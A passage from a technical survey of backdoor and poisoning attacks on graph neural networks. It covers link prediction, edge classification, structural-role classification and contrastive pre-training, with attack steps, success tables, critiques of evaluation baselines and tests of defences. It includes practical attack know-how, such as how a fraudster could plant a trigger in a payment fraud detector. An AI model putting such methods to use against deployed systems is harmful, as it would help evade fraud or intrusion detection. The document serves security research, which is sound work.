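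4. The attacker adds every trigger link that would lower the loss and removes every one that would raise it, then adjusts the new nodes' features in the same way.
5. The attacker records the poisoned pairs as linked, and the victim trains on the result. In the white-box version, the attacker updates the trigger at intervals during training.
6. At test time the attacker connects another unlinked pair to the new nodes in the same pattern, and the model should predict a link.

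The attack can create a link but cannot hide one. Its trigger may have at most five links. The two endpoints and two new nodes form six pairs, and the attack never changes the target pair, so the limit allows links between all the other pairs. When all five links are present, both new nodes are shared neighbours of the endpoints.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on four citation networks and on CS, a co-author network of computer scientists. The simplest victim model was the graph auto-encoder (GAE), a two-layer GCN that scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors. VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA are variants of GAE that constrain the vectors in different ways, and GIC adds information about clusters of nodes. The table shows white-box success rates at a poisoning ratio of 10%, averaged over the five models.

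| Dataset | Random subgraph | GTA | Random new nodes | Link-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55.6% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 88.3% |
| Cora_ML | 63.0% | 78.2% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| CiteSeer | 52.6% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| Pubmed | 61.0% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| CS | 48.0% | 48.0% | 49.1% | 63.2% |

Individual results for Link-Backdoor range from 51% (GAE on CS) to 100% (GIC on Cora_ML). Zheng and colleagues suggest that triggers work better in sparser networks, which fits the idea that many neighbours dilute a trigger's effect.

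The "random new nodes" attack uses as many trigger links as Link-Backdoor but places them at random and copies features from existing nodes. It still succeeds 61% of the time on average. Optimising the trigger helped most on GIC, where success rose from 36% to 91%, compared with a rise from 68% to 82% across the other four models.

Link-prediction studies mostly use AUC (area under the curve) to measure the damage to normal performance. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Link-Backdoor lowered it by 4.1 points on average. A model's owner would probably notice the largest drop, which was 18 points for GIC on Cora_ML.

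The black-box version's success rate was only 2.8 points lower on average, so the attacker hardly needs to know the victim's model. The attack was weaker on DeepWalk and node2vec, two older methods that learn node vectors from random walks and ignore node features. It succeeded against them 43% to 53% of the time and cut their AUC by 11 to 25 points.

### One trigger node for every pair

Sun and colleagues' attack uses neither gradients nor a surrogate model. The trigger is the same new node for every pair of nodes.

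1. The attacker counts how many nodes have each feature and gives the trigger node only the rarest ones. On Cora, the default of 1% of features comes to 14 words. That is a normal number for a paper there, but an unusual combination.
2. The attacker picks the unlinked pairs whose endpoints have the fewest features in total, so that little competes with the trigger's features.
3. The attacker joins the trigger node to both ends of each pair and records the pair as linked. The victim then trains on this graph.
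4. At test time, the attacker joins the same node to both ends of the target pair.

The next table shows success rates when the number of poisoned pairs equals 1% of the number of nodes. Physics is a larger co-author network.

| Dataset | GAE | VGAE | ARGA | ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| CiteSeer | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| CS | 98.4% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 93.7% |
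| Physics | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 97.1% |

The AUC fell by at most 0.6 points and sometimes rose. (Sun and colleagues also report results at 2% and 5%, but their figures for CS at those rates nearly duplicate the ones for CiteSeer, in both success and AUC, which looks like a copying error.)

These rates are far above those of Link-Backdoor, particularly on CS, but the two papers count success differently. Zheng and colleagues count only pairs that the clean model correctly classifies as unlinked, whereas Sun and colleagues count every triggered pair that the backdoored model predicts as linked, including any that a clean model would have linked without a trigger. The AUC doesn't show how many such pairs there are, because it depends only on how the model ranks pairs. A model can have a high AUC and still put many unlinked pairs above its threshold for predicting a link.

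The attack also works surprisingly well with very little poisoning. At a rate of 0.2%, the attacker poisons about five pairs on Cora, which has 5,429 links, and the attack on GAE still succeeds 95.4% of the time. Either the model learns the odd features from a handful of examples, or joining two nodes to the same neighbour raises their score without much learning. The explanation may differ between models. When the rate rose from 0.2% to 5%, success on Cora rose by only 4 points with GAE but by 20 points with ARVGA, so poisoning must account for at least 20 points of the attack's success rate on ARVGA.

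### Links that change over time

*Dyn-Backdoor* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) attacks models that predict the links in a graph's next snapshot from a series of earlier snapshots, such as records of who emailed whom in each period. The attacker may want the model to predict a link that will not appear or to miss one that will. The trigger is a sequence of small subgraphs, one for each snapshot.

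1. A generator network proposes trigger links for each snapshot. It contains an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences.
2. A link-prediction model makes a forecast from the altered sequence. The loss adds the error on the target link to half the error on the whole next snapshot, so the trigger should change the target and little else.
3. The attacker keeps only the links with the largest gradients, updates the generator and repeats the process. The trigger with the lowest loss goes into the training data, at a poisoning ratio of 5%.
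4. At test time, the attacker inserts the trigger into the recent history.

The trigger's size limit grows with the network. To hide a link, the attacker may change up to five links per 100 nodes in each snapshot. That allows eight changes in an email network of 167 employees and about 100 in the largest dataset, which contains emails among 2,029 people from the 2016 Democratic National Committee leak. To create a link, the limit is three per 100 nodes. Sun and colleagues need two links per target pair, regardless of network size.

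Chen and colleagues used five victim models, all autoencoders or recurrent networks that take the table of links directly as input. The experiments show that backdoors can work on dynamic link prediction, but they provide little evidence about GNNs for the same task because none of the five models is a message-passing GNN.

In the network of 167 employees, the results depended heavily on whether the attacker had designed the trigger on the victim's own model.

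| Goal | Trigger designed on the victim model | Trigger designed on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a link | 87% on average (63–100%) | 62% on average (15–99%) |
| Create a link | 92% on average (73–100%) | 79% on average (47–99%) |

The abstract's claim of more than 90% success holds for only some models. On the Democratic National Committee emails, the attack hid links from one model 45.5% of the time, while a simpler gradient attack succeeded 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the generator has difficulty finding good triggers in a large, sparse network.

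Their choice of targets is stricter than in the other studies. They tried to hide 50 links that the clean model had predicted with a confidence above 0.9, and to create 50 that it had scored below 0.1. Ordinary mistakes on the unaltered data therefore cannot explain a success on these pairs. The trigger might still fool a clean model, though, because editing the history around two people may change even a clean model's forecast of whether they will email each other.

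### Shared neighbours are ordinary evidence for a link

Two people with many friends in common are likely to know each other. Link predictors relied on this long before GNNs. The simplest method counts the shared neighbours of $a$ and $b$. Another, called resource allocation, gives more weight to shared neighbours that have few links of their own:

$$\mathrm{RA}(a,b) = \sum_{w \in N(a)\cap N(b)} \frac{1}{\deg(w)}$$

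Suppose two people have no friends in common, and an attacker opens $m$ new accounts and links each to both people. The table shows how much this raises the two scores. The last column gives the trigger's coefficient in a dot product after one round of averaging, assuming each person started with three neighbours and all the new accounts have the same features.

| New shared neighbours ($m$) | Shared-neighbour count | Resource allocation | Trigger's coefficient in the dot product |
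|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 |

Under resource allocation, one new account counts as much as 50 real shared friends with 100 links each. The "trigger" works on both of the older methods, even though neither has any trained weights in which someone could plant a backdoor.

A GNN that scores pairs by their dot product may be just as easy to push into predicting a link. If two nodes have unrelated vectors, their dot product is zero and the predicted probability is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, which is the usual threshold for predicting a link. A small positive contribution from a shared neighbour can therefore be enough to cross it. The confidence figures for Link-Backdoor suggest that this often happened. On GAE and its three variants, the pairs that the attack moved into the "linked" class had an average predicted probability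 of only 0.54 to 0.65, apart from one case of 0.71. But on GIC, the average was above 0.98 for three of the five datasets.

A clean-model baseline is therefore essential in link prediction, but it is reported for only one of the four attacks. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025) describes a trigger made of one shared neighbour, called a bridge node. Unlike in Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker creates a separate node for each pair and makes it look as though it belongs there.

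The attacker counts how many of the two endpoints and their neighbours have each feature, then assigns features to the bridge node at random, with a higher probability for common ones. If the most common feature occurs in ten of these nodes and another occurs in four, the bridge node gets the second feature with a probability of $\log 5/\log 11$, or 67%. Any feature that occurs at all has a probability of at least 30%. The number of poisoned pairs equals 1% of the number of training links, and the attacker chooses the pairs that a clean GAE scores lowest.

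As a baseline, the researchers trained on clean data and added bridge nodes only at test time. Poisoning the training data as well raised the success rate by only about 5 to 9 points across five datasets and four models. For GAE on CiteSeer, the full attack succeeded more than 91% of the time, so a clean model must have predicted a link for over 80% of the triggered pairs. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from adding nodes at test time, which NIST classifies as evasion.

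According to the paper, the bridge node brings the two endpoints' vectors so close together that the model can fit the false label with very little change to its weights. This preserves normal performance but also means the model learns little from the poisoned data, which helps explain the small effect. The bridge node's features mattered about as much as the poisoning. On CiteSeer, replacing them with random features lowered success by 10.4 points on average.

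| Attack | Pairs that count in the test | Clean model tested with the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Link-Backdoor | Unlinked pairs that the clean model classifies correctly | No |
| Single trigger node | All unlinked target pairs | No |
| Dyn-Backdoor | Links with clean confidence above 0.9, and non-links below 0.1 | No |
| Bridge node | Unlinked target pairs | Yes, and poisoning added 5 to 9 points |

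The other attacks may depend more on poisoning than this one does. A bridge node imitates natural evidence for a link, whereas Sun and colleagues give their trigger node the rarest features in the data. Their node also has many neighbours, 56 on Cora once the attacker adds a target pair. Under resource allocation, it therefore adds only 1/56 to the pair's score, compared with 1/2 for a bridge node. A GCN likewise gives less weight to neighbours with many links. These differences make it more plausible that the model learned to recognise the node, but confirming this would require an experiment on a clean model.

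The need for a shared neighbour also limits where these attacks can work. Anyone who publishes a paper can cite two others, but on a social network both people would have to accept a friend request from a fake account. Zheng and colleagues and *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks* both give online shops as an example target. In a plain purchase network, however, links join customers only to products, so no node can be a neighbour of both a customer and a product, and neither single-node trigger could exist. Link-Backdoor's two nodes could still link the customer to the real product through a fake product and then a fake customer, but the attacker would need a record of the real customer buying the fake product.

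### What a backdoor on edge classification would need

No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in a GNN that labels existing edges, whether those edges are network connections, payments, signed links (such as trust and distrust) or relations in knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things.

The closest work on network connections, *On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network*, uses a GNN to detect evasion attacks, not backdoors. For payments, the closest evidence is the GTA attack on Bitcoin transactions, where each transaction was a node, not an edge.

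The design of edge classifiers gives some idea of what an attack would involve. If the classifier uses the edge's own features $x_{ij}$ alongside the endpoint vectors and its final step is linear, the score for a class is

$$s = w_1^\top h_i + w_2^\top h_j + w_3^\top x_{ij} + b$$

An attacker could put the trigger in any of the three inputs, but the edge's own features look most promising. Changing these features by $\delta$ moves the score by $w_3^\top \delta$, however many neighbours the endpoints have. By contrast, averaging over neighbours dilutes the effect of a trigger node attached to a well-connected endpoint. The attacker would also need to control only one endpoint, since a payer can choose the amount and timing of a payment without the recipient's help. Such an attack would make little use of the graph and would essentially be a backdoor in an ordinary tabular classifier.

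The graph matters more if the model has no separate input for the edge's features. Suppose a model for network traffic averages the features of all connections at each machine, then classifies a connection using the vectors of the two machines it links. On a server with 1,000 connections, a trigger in one of them makes up 0.1% of the server's average. The attacker could open many more connections with the trigger, but this would also change the model's input for every other connection to that server.

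The attacker also needs the training data to include edges that have both the trigger and the target label. How hard this is depends on who supplies the labels.

| Type of edge | Features the attacker could set | How a false label could enter the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | Timing and size of the traffic | The operator misses an attack and records it as harmless, or someone publishes a tampered dataset |
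| Payment | Amount and time | Nobody reports the fraud |
| Signed link | Often none | The user who makes the link also chooses its sign |
| Relation in a knowledge graph | Often none | A contributor enters the wrong relation |

A fraudster may be able to poison the training data of a payment fraud detector without access to the labelling process. If past frauds went unnoticed, they may be in the data with false labels, as legitimate payments. A fraudster who used the same unusual amount in each of them would have poisoned the data, with that amount as the trigger. The fraudster could also send harmless payments with the trigger between their own accounts. Those payments would be correctly labelled, so this would be a clean-label attack and the model would learn the trigger more slowly.

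For signed links and relation types, the trigger would usually have to act through the edge's endpoints. For example, the attacker could attach new nodes to one or both, as in link prediction. Shared neighbours would be less of a confounder here, because every edge in the data already exists and the model predicts only its label. A clean model would still be needed as a baseline. Most payments are legitimate, so a clean model may miss many frauds anyway, and a trigger made of ordinary-looking amounts could make it miss more without any poisoning.

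### Defences tested on edges

The survey by Yang and colleagues lists three defences, all of which work on whole graphs rather than edges. The only edge-level tests of defences come from researchers who wanted to show that their own attacks could withstand them, and Sun and colleagues tested no defences.

Zheng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the injected nodes' features at test time, which lowered Link-Backdoor's success rate by 8.3 points on average. The test is weak evidence about realistic defences, because a defender who knew which nodes the attacker had injected could delete them. Chen and colleagues state that Dyn-Backdoor still succeeds more than 90% of the time against a defence they devised. This can only be true of the easier cases, because the attack succeeded less often than that against some models with no defence.

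*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks* tested two defences against bridge nodes. One changes 10% of the node feature entries at test time, and it reduced the attack's success only slightly. The other cleans the graph before training by deleting the 2% of links whose endpoints have the least similar features and adding the same number of links between similar nodes that were not linked. This made the attack more successful on every dataset and model. The bridge nodes resemble their neighbours by design, so the defence mostly leaves their links in place. It also makes the rest of the graph more homophilous, which helps the model learn to predict links between similar nodes.

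The same cleaning might work better against Sun and colleagues' trigger, because its rare features make it unlike its neighbours. The paper argues that a node with so many links and such odd features would be easy to detect and remove, but it reports no test of this.

Even perfect cleaning of the training data would do little against bridge nodes. It would remove only the 5 to 9 points that poisoning adds to the success rate, and the trigger succeeded over 80% of the time against a clean GAE model on CiteSeer. To stop the remaining attacks, a defender would have to check new links at prediction time, for example by ignoring shared neighbours that joined the network only recently.

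## What would a backdoor on structural role classification be?

A node's structural role depends on the links around it, and most triggers change those links. An attack may therefore change the node's correct label as well as the model's prediction. By contrast, a fraudulent payment remains fraudulent whatever the attacker attaches to either end of it.

There seems to be no published backdoor attack on structural role classification. The closest poisoning studies are *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) and *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018). They target DeepWalk and related methods, which mostly give similar vectors to nearby nodes and are poor at recognising roles. We have to infer what a backdoor would do here from research on how models learn roles and from attacks on other tasks.

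### How models learn roles

Two nodes have the same role if their surroundings have the same shape, even when the nodes are far apart or in separate networks. *RolX* (Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues, 2012) contrasts roles with communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves. In a network of co-authors, the RolX method found four roles, including one for prolific authors who bridge groups. A standard algorithm divided the same network into 22 communities.

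For each node, RolX counts things such as its neighbours and the links among them, then adds averages and maxima of these counts over the neighbours. These values form a table $V$ with one row per node, which RolX approximates as $V \approx GF$, where $G$ gives each node's degree of membership in each role and $F$ relates the roles to the counts. RolX uses the number of roles that compresses the table best.

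Henderson and colleagues point out that the problem is ill-defined until someone chooses what to count. The same trigger might change a node's role under one choice but not under another.

Ribeiro, Saverese and Figueiredo (2017), in *struc2vec*, compare the degrees around two nodes $u$ and $v$, one step further out each time:

$$f_k(u,v) = f_{k-1}(u,v) + g\big(s(R_k(u)),\, s(R_k(v))\big), \qquad d(a,b) = \frac{\max(a,b)}{\min(a,b)} - 1$$

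The set $R_k(u)$ contains the nodes exactly $k$ steps from $u$, and $s$ lists their degrees in order. The function $g$ matches two nodes' lists to minimize the sum of the differences $d$ between matched degrees. The sum starts from zero, so two nodes with identical surroundings have a distance of zero. Random walks then move mostly between nodes at small distances, and nodes that often occur together on these walks get similar vectors.

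*Learning Structural Node Embeddings via Diffusion Wavelets* (Donnat, Zitnik and colleagues, 2017) describes GraphWave, a method that simulates releasing one unit of heat at a node and calculates how the heat spreads along the links. The node's vector summarises how much heat the other nodes receive but ignores which nodes they are, so two distant nodes with the same surroundings get nearly the same vector.

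Donnat and colleagues tested these methods on graphs they built so that they knew every node's role, such as a ring with five-node "houses" attached. A classifier labelled 100% of nodes correctly with RolX or GraphWave vectors, 99% with struc2vec and 13% with DeepWalk.

GNNs can learn roles too. In *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?*, Fox and Rajamanickam (2019) trained a GIN on a ring with 333 houses and six roles, using degree as the only feature. It predicted the roles almost perfectly and needed only one labelled node per role. An attacker could attach triggers and change labels in such a graph just as in any other node classification task.

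### When the trigger changes the true role

Suppose a node $v$ is one of the five tips of a star, so its only link is to the centre. The attacker creates three new nodes, joins them in a triangle and links one of them to $v$.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of $v$ | 1 | 2 |
| Degrees of nodes one step away | 5 | 3, 5 |
| Degrees of nodes two steps away | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
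| Other nodes within two steps | 5 | 8 |
| Links among all these nodes | 5 | 9 |
| Triangles | 0 | 1 |

Before the attack, removing $v$ would not have disconnected any other nodes. Now $v$ is the only connection between the star and the triangle, so any scheme that distinguishes tips from bridges should give it a new role. If the attacker's target class is "bridge" and the model predicts "bridge", that prediction is correct, and the poisoned examples have only taught the model to recognize bridges.

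The struc2vec distance between the old and new surroundings of $v$ is 3.67. The degree of $v$ contributes 1, the nodes one step away 0.67 and those two steps away 2. If $v$ had started with 101 links, its degree would have contributed only 0.01, so its role would probably not have changed. But the trigger would also have been weaker. In a GNN that averages over a node and its neighbours, the attached node supplies a third of the first-layer average at a host with one link and about 1% at a host with 101. The trigger is therefore strongest at hosts with few links, where it is also most likely to change the correct role.

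Under the strictest definition of a role, the usual kind of backdoor is impossible. Fox and Rajamanickam note that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test can verify the roles in their graph. In one version of the test, every node starts with a colour that stands for its degree. In each round, it gets a new colour determined by its own colour and its neighbours' colours. A GNN with $K$ layers and no features except degree must give the same output for any two nodes that have the same colour after $K$ rounds. If the role is that colour, a trigger can change the prediction only by changing the role.

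The attacker can still make the model wrong about the new role, for example by getting it to classify $v$ as a hub. A suitable success rate would be

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(G+\Delta)_v = y_t \;\big|\; r(G+\Delta)_v \ne y_t\big)$$

where $r$ is a rule that computes the true role from the graph. The usual measure excludes nodes that belonged to the target class before the attack. This one excludes nodes that belong to it afterwards.

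In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to test-time attacks. They counted a changed prediction as a successful attack only if the prediction of a reference classifier, used as a proxy for the true class, stayed the same. To measure how often a node's true class changes, they generated graphs with two communities, where they could calculate each node's most likely class exactly. They then linked nodes to members of the other community.

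| Links added to the node | Class changed, features almost useless | Class changed, features almost sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Its degree plus 2 | 100% | 9.1% |

These labels are communities rather than roles, so the percentages do not apply to role classification. The contrast between the columns probably still holds there, because a role classifier often has only features computed from the links.

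The same problem affects tests with random noise. Donnat and colleagues added 10% more links at random to the ring of houses but kept the original labels. Accuracy fell to 87% with GraphWave, 82% with RolX and 46% with struc2vec. Fox and Rajamanickam also kept the labels, intending them to mismatch the structure, and retrained the GIN on each noisy graph. With 25% more links, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell below 50%. But if a role is defined purely by structure, some predictions counted as errors may be correct for the altered graph.

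### Labels that structure only helps to predict

The best-known real datasets for this task avoid the problem because their labels do not come from the graph. Ribeiro and colleagues collected networks of airports in Brazil, the United States and Europe, linking two airports if commercial flights connect them. They ranked the airports by yearly flights or passengers and divided each ranking into four equal classes. *Distance Encoding* (2020), which uses the same networks, describes the task as inferring these classes from connectivity alone.

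If someone adds three fictitious airstrips and a route to the data, the real airport still handles as many passengers as before. Its label stays correct, so a backdoor clearly means that the model gives the wrong traffic level when the pattern is present.

The clean-model baseline could still be high. Busy airports tend to have many routes, and on the Brazilian network a classifier using only degree did slightly better than one using node2vec. Extra routes may therefore lead even a clean model to predict a busier class, much as shared neighbours lead a clean link predictor to predict a link. An attack targeting the quietest class would be a better test, because the added routes should push a clean model towards busier classes instead.

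Henderson and colleagues studied a more plausible target for an attacker. They classified computers on company networks by their main type of traffic (web, address lookup or file sharing), using labels taken from the contents of the traffic. A classifier trained on roles from one network was 85% accurate on another, compared with 71% for one that used the raw counts. Someone who runs a file-sharing computer could open a few connections to their own machines in a fixed pattern. Most of the traffic would still be file sharing, so the label would still be correct, and nobody else would have to accept the connections.

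### Triggers in graphs without node features

The closest experiment to a backdoor based only on links comes from whole-graph classification. *BadImplant* includes two collections of Reddit threads, in which nodes are users, links are replies and the label is the forum. The nodes have no features, so the researchers used each node's degree as its feature. As on MNIST, they planted three triggers at once.

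| Dataset | Forums | Success, attached triggers | Success, overwritten links | Clean model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 11 | 98.7–99.6% | 57–87% | 49.6% |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 5 | 96.4–99.3% | 37–82% | 56.6% |

Attaching the triggers lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Some test graphs already belong to the target class, and there is no clean-model baseline, but adding up the three rates, as for MNIST, gives a rough estimate of the effect of poisoning. A clean model should respond almost identically to all the triggers, so its rates should add up to about 100% at most. The rates for attached triggers add up to more than 290% on both datasets, so poisoning must account for most of the effect.

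The results also suggest that a GNN can learn more about a group's links than whether they are dense. Zhang and colleagues could draw a new random trigger for every graph without lowering the attack's success rate. In *BadImplant*, however, three random triggers generated with identical settings lead to three different labels, so the model must tell them apart, perhaps just by their exact numbers of links.

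Attached triggers may work better here because their nodes have the same degrees every time, except for the one that links to the thread. When the attacker instead overwrites links among existing users, those users keep their other links, so their degrees differ from thread to thread.

The triggers are large. In an average thread of the bigger dataset, which has 391 nodes and 457 links, the default trigger adds 39 nodes and about 148 links. Larger triggers worked best when they were sparser. The best densities were 2% to 10% for triggers 20% of the average thread's size, and 10% to 20% for triggers 5% of its size. The highest average success came from a size of 10% and a density of 20%. In all these cases, trigger nodes average between about 1.5 and 8 links inside the trigger. The number of links per node may therefore matter more than density, which would make sense for a model whose only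 feature is degree.

An attacker may not do as well against single nodes, for several reasons. In graph classification, pooling includes all 39 trigger nodes wherever they attach, and four fixed rules for choosing the attachment point all gave success rates between 97.8% and 99.4%. A node classifier responds only to trigger nodes within a few steps of the target, and their influence must pass through the attaching link. That link adds about 0.2% to the links of an average thread, but it doubles the degree of a node that had only one link. Attaching the trigger may also change the node's structural role, whereas it doesn't change which forum a thread belongs to.

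Attacks on node classifiers do not fill the gap, because even those that learn the trigger's links, such as *BadGCL*, learn its features too.

### Defences without features to compare

*BadImplant* tests two defences. The first, randomised smoothing, classifies 100 copies of a graph with random noise added to the node features and takes a majority vote. On the Reddit threads, the attack's success rate stayed around 99% at every noise level, and clean accuracy fell by less than 5%. On MNIST, the success rate stayed above 90% even when the noise cut clean accuracy from 90% to 60%.

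The Reddit result is weak evidence about smoothing in general. The noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.8, while the average trigger node had more than seven links, so the noise would barely have hidden the pattern unless the researchers had rescaled the degrees. The noise also left every link in place. Dong and colleagues describe a version of smoothing that classifies random subsamples of the graph instead, which could break up a trigger made of links.

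The second defence, fine-pruning, retrains the model on a small clean sample and removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean graphs. On both Reddit datasets, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time when pruning had halved clean accuracy. Fine-pruning does not depend on node features, so a defender could also try it on a role classifier.

Many defences for node classifiers need features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumptions behind several of them and proposes CoGBD, which looks for nodes whose features do not fit their neighbourhood. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses the opposite clue, that generated trigger nodes have features too similar to one another. The last column below is inferred from how the methods work.

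| Defence | What it treats as suspicious | Likely problem with structural roles |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity pruning | A link between nodes with dissimilar features | If degree is the only feature, the cosine similarity of any two linked nodes is 1 |
| Outlier detection | A node unlike the clean data | Rare roles, such as large hubs, are outliers too |
| Over-similarity | Trigger nodes with nearly identical features | The tips of an ordinary star all have the same degree |
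| CoGBD | A node that does not fit its neighbours | Hubs normally differ from their neighbours |
| RIGBD | A node whose prediction changes greatly when links are dropped | Dropping an ordinary link can change the true role |

Encoding each degree as a separate category would not make similarity pruning work. Two nodes would have a similarity of 1 if their degrees were equal and 0 otherwise, so the defence might remove every edge between a star's centre and its tips.

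Networks in which linked nodes differ can also be harder to attack. *FedLSG* (2026) tested backdoors on Chameleon, a network of this kind with 2,277 nodes, and found that they succeeded only when they also reduced clean accuracy. Its conclusion that such attacks are not applicable to these networks is too strong, since BA-Logic succeeded at least 93% of the time on four of them.

*FedLSG* describes each node by how often it occurs in different small subgraphs. On Chameleon, this nearly restored the accuracy lost to an untargeted poisoning attack. The approach suits structural roles because it needs no features, but a trigger made of links also changes these counts.

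A defence can also make a model too stable. Gosch and colleagues found that every GNN they tested often kept its prediction after the true class had changed. A defender wants the prediction of an airport's traffic level to stay the same when a few links are added, but an unchanged prediction would be wrong for the node that became a bridge.

### An experiment that would answer the question

The pieces for a direct test already exist.

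1. Build a ring with houses and stars attached, following Donnat and colleagues, and make the stars range from 3 to 100 tips. Train a GIN with degree as its only feature. Use a fixed rule to compute the true role of any node in any graph, such as the role of the nearest unaltered node by struc2vec distance.
2. Choose two triggers, a triangle and a complete subgraph of five nodes. The roof of every house is already a triangle, while the complete subgraph occurs nowhere. The comparison matters because *Motif-Backdoor* (2022), an attack on whole-graph classifiers, found that the frequency of the trigger subgraph can affect success, according to *No Matter What You Do* (2024).
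3. Attach a trigger to 5% of the labelled nodes and give them a target role that the trigger does not create.
4. Train three models: one on clean data, one on the triggered nodes with the target label, and one on the same nodes with their recomputed true roles.
5. Attach the trigger to test nodes in a new graph, one at a time. Count only nodes whose true role afterwards is not the target, and report success separately for hosts of low and high degree.
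6. Repeat the test on the US airports with the quietest class as the target, leaving the traffic labels unchanged.

The model trained on true roles is an essential control. If it puts as many triggered nodes in the target class as the model trained on false labels, the apparent backdoor comes from unfamiliar structure rather than the poisoned labels. If the model trained on false labels puts clearly more triggered nodes in the target class than both other models, that would show that poisoning planted a backdoor.

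The US network is the best of the three for the last step. Holding out a fifth of its 1,190 airports would leave about 178 test airports outside the target class, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. The same split of the Brazilian network would leave only about 20 such airports.

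## Can one planted backdoor work across several tasks?

Most evidence that backdoors carry over to new tasks comes from applying the same attack method separately to each task. Xi and colleagues tested GTA on both graph classification and node classification, but they designed new triggers and backdoored a new model each time. An attacker would gain more from a single backdoor that still works when others reuse the model or data for a different task. For example, if a social network used one tampered GNN both to detect fake accounts and to suggest friends, the same trigger might affect both.

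GTA's backdoor in a pre-trained model did survive when the victim added a new classifier, but the model still labelled whole molecules.

### How a shared encoder could spread a backdoor

The encoder is the part of a GNN that computes the node vectors. Developers often pre-train an encoder on unlabelled data and then add a small output layer for each task, so damage to the encoder can affect every task. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) exploits this with ordinary poisoning. The attacker changes links to make the encoder's vectors worse, which should lower performance on several tasks at once.

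Suppose a backdoor makes the encoder give every triggered node nearly the same vector $h^*$. A new node classifier would then give all these nodes the same label, and a link predictor that uses dot products would predict links between them. An edge classifier would receive $h^*$ for each triggered endpoint. A graph classifier's output might barely change, because pooling would mix one altered vector with those of all the other nodes.

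An attacker who controls the vector does not necessarily control the label, because a new classifier might put $h^*$ in any class. A fraudster, for example, gains nothing from a trigger that leads to the label "fraud".

### Backdoors in contrastive pre-training

GCBA, the attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, deals with this problem by assuming that the attacker knows some nodes of the target class. It targets contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels. A contrastive method makes two altered copies, or views, of a graph, for example by deleting random links. One common version computes vectors $u_i$ and $u_i'$ for each node $i$ from the two views and minimises

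$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,u_i')/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,u_i')/\tau} + \sum_{k \ne i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,u_k')/\tau}}$$

The loss is small when a node's two vectors resemble each other more than they resemble other nodes' vectors. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs.

GCBA's trigger is one attached node. The attacker can poison the training graph, alter the weights of a trained encoder, or search for a trigger that already works on an unmodified encoder. In each case, the victim then trains a new classifier on the encoder's vectors. The results in the table are averages over five networks and three contrastive methods.

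| What the attacker changes | Limit on changes to the trigger node's features | Average success (range) | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graph: the trigger node attached to 10% of target-class nodes | 30% | 94% (73–100%) | 0.6 points |
| Encoder weights | 1% | 95% (82–100%) | 9.8 points |
| Nothing before test time | 15% | 92% (65–100%) | None |

The last row covers what the researchers call a natural backdoor, which is evasion in NIST's terms. So an untampered encoder is almost as easy to exploit as a backdoored one if the attacker can optimise the trigger against it. Tampering makes the trigger less conspicuous, though. On Cora, the limits allow about 14 changed words when the attacker alters the weights and about 215 when the encoder is untouched. Natural triggers also worked less reliably on encoders trained with a different contrastive method.

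The poisoning attack exploits the random deletion of links. Sometimes the trigger's link remains in only one of the two views (42% of the time if each view drops 30% of links). Training then pulls the vector of the triggered node towards that of the same node without the trigger. Since this node belongs to the target class, the encoder learns to place triggered nodes near that class.

A test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggests that this mismatch is not the most important part of the attack, although they had expected it to be. The attack succeeded 81% of the time when the trigger's link was always in exactly one view, 96% with ordinary random deletion, and 100% when the link was always in both views. With no trigger in the training graph, the rate was 7%. If the test nodes still carried the trigger in that case, poisoning must account for nearly all of the effect.

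They also report a "flipping rate", which leaves out nodes that the clean classifier already puts in the target class without a trigger. On DBLP, a citation network, a simple version of the poisoning attack that used an existing node as the trigger had a success rate of 88% and a flipping rate of zero. GCBA's rates were 95% and 73%. The flipping rate corrects for the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but it is not a clean-model baseline, because the clean classifier is never run on inputs that contain the trigger.

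All these tests use node classification. GCBA's backdoor survives a new classifier, but the experiments do not show whether it survives a new task.

### From protein graphs to citation networks

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a backdoor transfers between tasks. In graph prompt learning, the user leaves a pre-trained encoder unchanged and trains a small add-on, the prompt, to adapt it to a new task. In the ProG method, the prompt is a set of extra nodes inserted into the input graph. In GraphPrompt, it is a vector that reweights the node vectors before pooling.

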